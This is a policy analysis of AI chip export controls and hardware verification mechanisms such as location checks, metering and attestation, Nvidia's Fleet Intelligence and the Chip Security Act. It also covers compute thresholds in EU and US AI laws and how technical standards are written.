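In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to supply certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless BIS has approved the designer or the packaging company, or the designer counts as "authorised". An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and give the foundry information to pass to BIS. Since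 April 2026 it must also have applied for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after the application. The rule relies on facts that manufacturers can check, such as the production process and transistor count, so manufacturers depend less on what customers tell them.

It is unclear how much of this still applies. McGuire, the former White House and State Department official, argued in May 2026 that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to apply the extra scrutiny, according to Tolomia. The likely reason is that the foundry rule took its worldwide licence requirement from the same paragraph of the regulations as the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in 2025 and has since largely rescinded.

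## Checks built into the chips

Investigators looking for diverted chips depend on shipping papers and site visits, but smugglers can forge the papers and deceive the inspectors. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers with labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the scheme as a warning to inspectors. A dummy server can't sign a message with the secret key that the manufacturer stored in the real chip, even if its label is convincing. Such keys support many hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on, verify or limit how people use the chip.

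### How a chip shows where it is

Location verification takes three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can send a recorded reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most

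200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km

away. A radio signal can travel at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit to 750 km. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km from it, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Any reply within about 13 milliseconds rules China out, however the signal travelled.

A slow reply does not show whether a chip is nearby or far away, because internet traffic takes detours and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip just across the border in Malaysia might take 25 milliseconds to reply, long enough for a signal to reach China and return. Regulators therefore need landmarks close to the data centres they want to check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down a location by combining measurements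 from several landmarks, and suggests supplementing the internet with satellite links.

An owner can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, but making a distant chip look close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use a fast private cable. This might work if the landmark's distance estimate is based on typical internet speeds, but not if it is based on the speed of light. To beat the speed-of-light test, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's key onto a device in Singapore or take over the landmark.

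The check also works only while a chip is running and connected, so it can't track chips that are moved from a Malaysian warehouse to China while switched off. A registry of chips and their approved sites would help, because officials could treat a chip that gives no signal for weeks after delivery as missing and send an inspector.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari draws on the same earlier study but puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million is only about a tenth of the $120 million H100 order that smugglers sent through Malaysia.

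### Controlling how someone uses a chip

A location check doesn't reveal who uses a chip or why. A Chinese company can rent chips in Singapore, and all of those chips will pass the check. Other mechanisms would measure or restrict the work the chips do.

Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the firmware gives access to them. A stronger meter would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in

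10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about a month. The owner would then have to ask for more.

With an expiring licence, the chip checks for a recent authorisation signed by a regulator or the manufacturer, and slows down or stops without one. In a scheme from RAND, the American research institute, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler could still sell such chips, but a buyer would need a hundred of them to do the work of one licensed chip. The basic technique exists already, since Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But a government cut off from AI chips would have much more reason to attack it than Intel's customers do.

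One design spreads up to 10,000 small locks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to protect a lock against attackers who manipulate its voltage or infer its secrets from its power use. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens it. Engineers could protect this enclosure more thoroughly than the small locks, but all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guard processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down.

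Limits on linking chips would let a customer run models on a small group of chips but not build a training cluster. BIS once asked for comments on capping data transfer with chips outside an approved group at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 within a group of H100s. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 13.5 minutes instead of about a second. But developers have learned to copy less often. The training sites for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, synchronised once every 38 minutes. Its weights take up about 20 gigabytes, so copying them under the cap would take only 20 seconds. The cap might still hold back much larger models, but Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what cap would stop frontier training without harming other scientific computing.

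Attestation is signed proof of what software a chip is running. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it, and a verifier compares the fingerprint with an approved version. Cloud customers use this to confirm that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. A regulator could use it to confirm that a meter or location check is still in place. Proving what a whole training run did is much harder. Ansari reports that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips could not yet cover work spread over many chips, which rules out using it for frontier training. One proposal would have chips record fingerprints of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could later rerun short stretches of the training and compare the results.

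### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce limits, and rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Many work outside the chip, including inspections, customer checks and export controls themselves. The ratings for those that rely on the chip are:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
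| Location check by software | Near-term | Silent chips, stolen keys |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research and development | No finished design |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term | Limited protection against an owner who opens the chip |
| Attestation that withstands a hostile state | Requires research and development | Physical attacks |
| Usage metering | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
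| Signed record of a training run | Requires research and development | No protocol that is both secure and efficient |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Requires research and development | New hardware; resistance from other governments |
| Limit on linking, built into the chip | Speculative | Training methods that need less communication |
| Approval of a training run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype; no rule for a government that fails to answer |

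None of the mechanisms in the table has the top rating. Everything Ansari considers deployable today works through records, power meters, site visits or the law. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and where sources disagreed he chose the more cautious view. The first row probably already deserves a rating one grade higher because of Nvidia's software.

### Nvidia's location software

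Researchers first built a rudimentary location check for the H100. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing its own, which would compare delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It presented the software as a way for data centre operators to monitor their chips, with location as an option, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. In May 2026, Nvidia released the software as Fleet Intelligence, free to operators of its three latest generations of data centre chips (Converge Digest, 2026).

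Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress. Cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, must install it and let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips (Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000) and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery.

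The software runs on the operator's server and sends readings from the chips to Nvidia. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide by the cloud software company Saturn Cloud, says signed attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older H100 and H200, Nvidia apparently has to trust reports from a machine the operator controls. Many of the chips in smuggling cases so far were from that older generation.

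Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses the software or whose chips stop reporting. If there are no consequences, a smuggler can remove the software instead of defeating it. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it checks, as it did from Megaspeed when its own review found no evidence of diversion. BIS or an independent auditor should therefore have access to the raw results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit such auditors, because even the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not pay for enough staff to do everything itself.

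### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Commerce Secretary would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

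The committee's text of the bill is looser than the tracking mandate news reports often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The Secretary could therefore accept audits without ever requiring a chip to send a signal. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* adds that the bill doesn't require companies to install remote off-switches, and that the Secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

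Rehman rightly points out that an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare the site, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. The bill should require audits at short notice. Another weakness is that the bill requires the mechanism to use techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. This favours location checks, which already exist, but gives the Secretary little basis for requiring meters or licences that engineers finish later.

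The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Two weeks later Nvidia imposed location checks on its customers, so such checks appear feasible, at least for its newer chips. A smaller chipmaker without a network of servers could still have trouble meeting the deadline.

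Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 3 December 2026. Negotiators were considering revised language for the annual defence bill, so the final text may differ from the committee's version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI security advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, but gave no separate figure for the Chip Security Act.

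### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its security. In July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained one. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* links the summons to American calls for location checks. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. The Chinese government also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator's questions may have had as much to do with trade as with security.

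The following month Nvidia argued publicly against building off-switches into chips, saying that hackers could exploit them and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against expiring licences and remote shutdown. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals and banks that had bought their chips lawfully.

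The argument is weaker against location checks, which only return a signed number and give nobody control over the chip. They also need not be secret. Foreign buyers still have to trust that Nvidia's firmware does nothing else, and a company that can update firmware remotely could add other functions later. Nvidia could reassure them by publishing the code for the check and letting outside laboratories test it. It built its Fleet Intelligence software partly from open-source components, but these run on the server and reveal little about the firmware inside the chip.

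The opposite worry is that the checks are too easy to break. Nvidia designed the H100's security to protect cloud customers from one another, but an owner with a laboratory can attack the chip directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 is probably not secure enough against firmware rollback, in which an owner reinstalls old firmware with a known flaw, and that regulators may need new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that a regime relying on the chips' own security might have to replace insecure chips.

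How much security a chip needs depends on the attacker. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack the software, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A state laboratory could open a chip and extract its key, but doing this thousands of times would be slow and expensive if every chip had a different key. States are more dangerous when they tamper with the design or the factory, because one change there can affect every chip. For export control, a lock that costs more to break than smuggling earns would be good enough. A treaty between rival states would need more, including seals that show inspectors whether someone has opened a chip.

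### Lost sales, privacy and older chips

In Townhall, the former congressman who compares chips with satellites argues that buyers facing these requirements may choose suppliers outside the United States. A neocloud in Malaysia might well resent software that reports to an American company. But it already needs a licence for advanced American chips, and proof of location could help it get one sooner. BIS could explicitly offer faster approval to operators that accept the checks. Buyers would have a much stronger reason to switch suppliers if the US government could turn off their chips, because a trade dispute could then shut down their business.

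Fleet Intelligence raises a privacy problem because it collects more than the chip's identity, its signature and the time, which are all a location check needs. It also monitors power, utilisation and memory traffic. These readings help operators find faults, but they could also let a supplier tell when a customer is training a large model. A legal requirement should cover only the location data and restrict who may see it. BIS would then learn less about suspicious use, but operators would have less reason to resist.

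No firmware update will reach a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre if its owner refuses to install it. For older chips that are still with their lawful buyers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that needs no new technology. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an operator had moved half of its chips to China, five requests would expose it with a probability of

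1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

If it had moved only a tenth, BIS would need 29 requests for a 95% chance of catching it.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one American facility, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace some 450 a year and hardly notice a request for 29 more. An operator with 2,400 chips would replace about 11, so the same request would nearly quadruple its replacements. BIS could lend substitute chips, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, or accept a lower chance of detection at small sites.

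Avellar and Grunewald's paper estimates that location checks will take about one year to develop, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. Nvidia's progress supports the shorter estimate for a basic version. Meters and licences need new hardware, which will take years to replace the chips now in use. A government that wants results in 2027 should therefore require signed location checks on new chips, inspect operators whose chips stop reporting their location, and use random returns for older chips. It can fund research on meters in the meantime, but it shouldn't delay the simpler checks until the meters are ready.

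## Setting a computing threshold that triggers a developer's duties

Export controls apply to companies that sell or hold chips, while other laws put duties on companies that train models. Lawmakers have to decide which models those laws cover. Since 2023 most have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must notify a regulator, test its model or publish a safety plan.

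Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using training compute to set the threshold. More training compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings greater ability, and a more able model can do more harm when people misuse it or rely on it too much. These relationships are imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Its main advantage is that developers plan large runs in detail and can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure from chip use without seeing the training data or the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small organisations, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding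 staff and experiments.

### Calculating the compute of a training run

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 H100s, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

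20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that several US states use. The cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so it passes the EU line after about 14 days. It reaches 10^26 after

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. If utilisation turns out to be 35%, that takes 165 days. A developer close to a line therefore can't be sure in advance which side it will end up on, though most runs are not that close.

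The architecture method needs no information about chips. It multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Unlike the TPP measure in export rules, a FLOP count does not depend on bit length, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations does not change the total for a given model and dataset.

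### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | What counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Training; stages not specified | Tell the government about training plans, protection of weights and results of adversarial tests |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | 10^25 | None | All work to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
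| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Report on each new model and on safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Close to California's |
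| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Modelled on California's law | Close to California's, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Once the developer of the 90-day run had settled its plan, it would expect to meet the threshold, so it could not wait for day 14. A model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer may contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of weights and the size of the dataset, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes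 Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains. A separate threshold of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and falls under lighter rules on documentation and copyright.

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only build applications on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers under New York's law.

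New York's Act changed before it took effect, so descriptions of it can be out of date. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a $100 million spending test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026) still lists the old spending test.

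The $500 million revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large company cannot escape it by training models in a subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell falls below the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 without having released a product. That would pay for a training run far above 10^26 FLOP, yet California would impose only the lighter duties on a company in this position.

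### The argument over validity

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve mainly as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold should have to notify the government and examine the model, and the results should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with American pollution control, where a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller assessment. A crude, easily applied measure is good enough when the duties it triggers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a company wrongly caught by a registration rule does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban on deployment would need a much better measure of risk.

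*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops comparatively small models. She observes that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion weights went from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years.

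Some of her examples compare models by their number of weights, but the laws count training compute. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many weights. However, Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, so the gap in compute is narrower. By the architecture method, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. The example still supports her point, but less strongly.

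She is more convincing on the special threshold for biology in the 2023 executive order. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on good data.

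Another objection, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds strengthen developers' existing incentive to use less compute. The added incentive is probably small. A developer that halves the compute of a $70 million training run already saves $35 million, and avoiding some reports adds little to that unless the run is close to the threshold.

### What reasoning models changed

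In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that works through long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make such models by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to practice problems, after pre-training, the main training run on text. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since later training usually took about 1% as much.

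Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods allow the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Take a model with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 afterwards. A developer using the new methods could match it with

10^25 + 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

California's law would cover the first model but not the second. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

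OpenAI's models show the same change. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but did better on coding and many other tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of previous generations. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included, but no law counts the compute used for experiments.

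This weakens an argument for thresholds in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which is that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times its compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models took less than 6.3 × 10^25. The EU's threshold would cover models of that size, but a threshold of 10^26 would not.

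Even the EU's line misses some strong models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that by its own account matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. Hooker had asked how regulators should count models of this design, and suggested including every part. Using all 671 billion weights in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and bring V3 under the EU rule, but it would count operations that never took place.

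Lawmakers did well to count the compute used for training after pre-training, despite advice to leave it out. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, so if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. It predicted that total training compute would then start growing again and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no reliable estimate of its training compute to check the prediction against.

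### Compute spent when the model runs

A reasoning model usually does better if it can think for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and picks the best answer. Neither adds to its training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that a user with enough computing power could make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. But giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might achieve little, because the model could not make good use of most of the extra compute.

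Adding this compute to the legal total would not solve the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, so a 10,000-token answer from a model like V3 takes

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^4 ≈ 7 × 10^14 FLOP.

Generating one answer, or even a thousand attempts at it, takes negligible compute compared with a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator instead counted all answers, about 13 billion of them would add up to 10^25 FLOP, and the model would exceed the threshold because it was popular. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. But running compute depends on the customer, so, as Ord points out, such a threshold would apply to a use of the model as well as to the model itself. It would be simpler for the regulator to require developers to test a model with as much running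 compute as a determined user could afford.

### Distilled and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into one that takes 10^24. In the EU, the original model's compute counts towards the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), so the small model stays above the threshold. New York's original Act covered a distilled model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's definition counts later changes to an existing model, but training a new small model on a larger one's outputs is probably not such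 a change.

The EU's approach is harder to apply when the two models belong to different companies. A company can distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers through an ordinary account, and may not know how much compute the competitor used.

The EU's rules also leave a gap for companies that modify an existing model. These companies take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, so hardly anyone will reach a third. Yet reasoning training that uses 1% of pre-training compute could match the gain from up to ten times more pre-training. An outside company could therefore make an open model far more capable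 without becoming responsible for it under the Act.

Hooker was therefore right that a fixed threshold would become outdated, and this happened faster than the gradual change Heim and Koessler had predicted. But they had also suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for better methods after pre-training, and the saving in compute turned out to be about that large. The 10^25 threshold still picked out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the companies regulators most wanted to hear from. Compute identifies well-resourced developers much more reliably than it ranks their models.

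### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In 2025, at least 201 models were above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 may have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

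Most figures for 2026 are forecasts. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) had projected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

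No good estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 figures as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect compute spent on each answer. Even for GPT-4.5, estimates fall on both sides of California's threshold. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, gives 100 to 200 times the 3 × 10^24 of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, or 3 to 6 × 10^26, which is above it. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* continues Epoch AI's series to August 2026 but warns that recent figures may change.

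Outsiders cannot check whether a company that does not report should have done so, but a regulator can if it has the power to demand the chip-hours and token counts behind a developer's estimate of the computing it used.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

A capability test measures something much closer to the danger than compute does, but it costs more and can't be run before the model exists. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer could keep a model's score low on a known test without making the model much weaker. The US executive order of June 2026 sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency chooses which models it covers, based on classified tests, so developers cannot work out for themselves whether the order applies to them. That may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a law with fines needs a threshold that companies can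 check.

Spending is easier to audit than ability because it appears in a company's accounts. New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute cost more than $100 million. As chips improve, a test like this exempts increasingly large training runs. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028, and models far above 10^26 FLOP would fall below the cost threshold. This makes spending a poor measure of danger, though lawmakers who want to spare small companies might welcome the exemption.

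A test based on company size avoids arguments about individual models. Revenue misses laboratories that sell nothing, so total research spending would be a better measure. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, more than a hundred times the price Heim and Koessler give for a run of 10^26 FLOP. No plausible change in training methods would take OpenAI below a threshold based on research spending. Such a threshold would also count experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It would still miss a small company that builds one dangerous model cheaply.

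Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would scrutinise the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that includes compute and test results. This would fix the workload in advance, but developers would learn only afterwards whether their model was covered, and many minor releases would enlarge the pool. A threshold at 10% of the compute used in the largest known training run would be simpler to apply. Epoch AI's median projection is that 11 notable models a year will exceed that level by 2030. But a model would leave the scheme when a bigger one appeared, even if it had not become any safer.

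The remaining option is to let an agency change the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms could justify lowering it, while growing numbers of covered models, or evidence that those models are harmless, could justify raising it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new law. California's technology department must recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

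A government writing such a rule now should probably require developers to notify it when a model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, count every stage of training by the developer, and treat distilled models as the EU does. It should also let an agency extend the rule to models below that threshold when tests show that they are dangerous. Stricter duties should depend on those tests, since the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model each year.

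## Writing technical standards and making them binding

A compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but laws usually describe those duties only briefly. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, without specifying a test or an acceptable result. In most industries, engineers supply such details in technical standards.

### How a committee writes a standard

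The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. A standard typically takes about three years:

1. A member proposes a title and a scope. Two-thirds of the members voting must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts.
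2. Those experts write a draft.
3. The committee comments, and the experts revise the text until they reach consensus. This doesn't mean unanimity, only that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point.
4. National bodies consult the public at home and vote. The draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so 11 countries out of 40 can block it.
5. ISO publishes the standard and sells copies. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs.

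A standard's scope can matter more than any later vote. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, so redrafting could not have turned it into a test of a model.

ISO does not pay the experts, so most of them work for organisations with a reason to send them. Working on a standard one day a week for three years takes about 140 days. A large developer can spare several people for this, but a small charity can hardly spare one. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted on the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. The EU pays a few consumer groups and trade unions to take part, but these groups have no vote.

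By contrast, NIST's staff write its documents at public expense and publish them for free. More than 240 organisations commented on its AI Risk Management Framework before NIST published it in January 2023, but NIST decided what to include.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A legislature can refer to a standard in a law. In Texas, since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI. California's SB 53 is looser because it lets large developers choose the standards, though they must publish how they incorporate national and international standards and then keep to what they published. A law that names one edition of a standard goes out of date, but accepting whatever edition is current lets the standards committee change legal duties without a vote in the legislature.

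Congress can also commission a new standard. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September 2026, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

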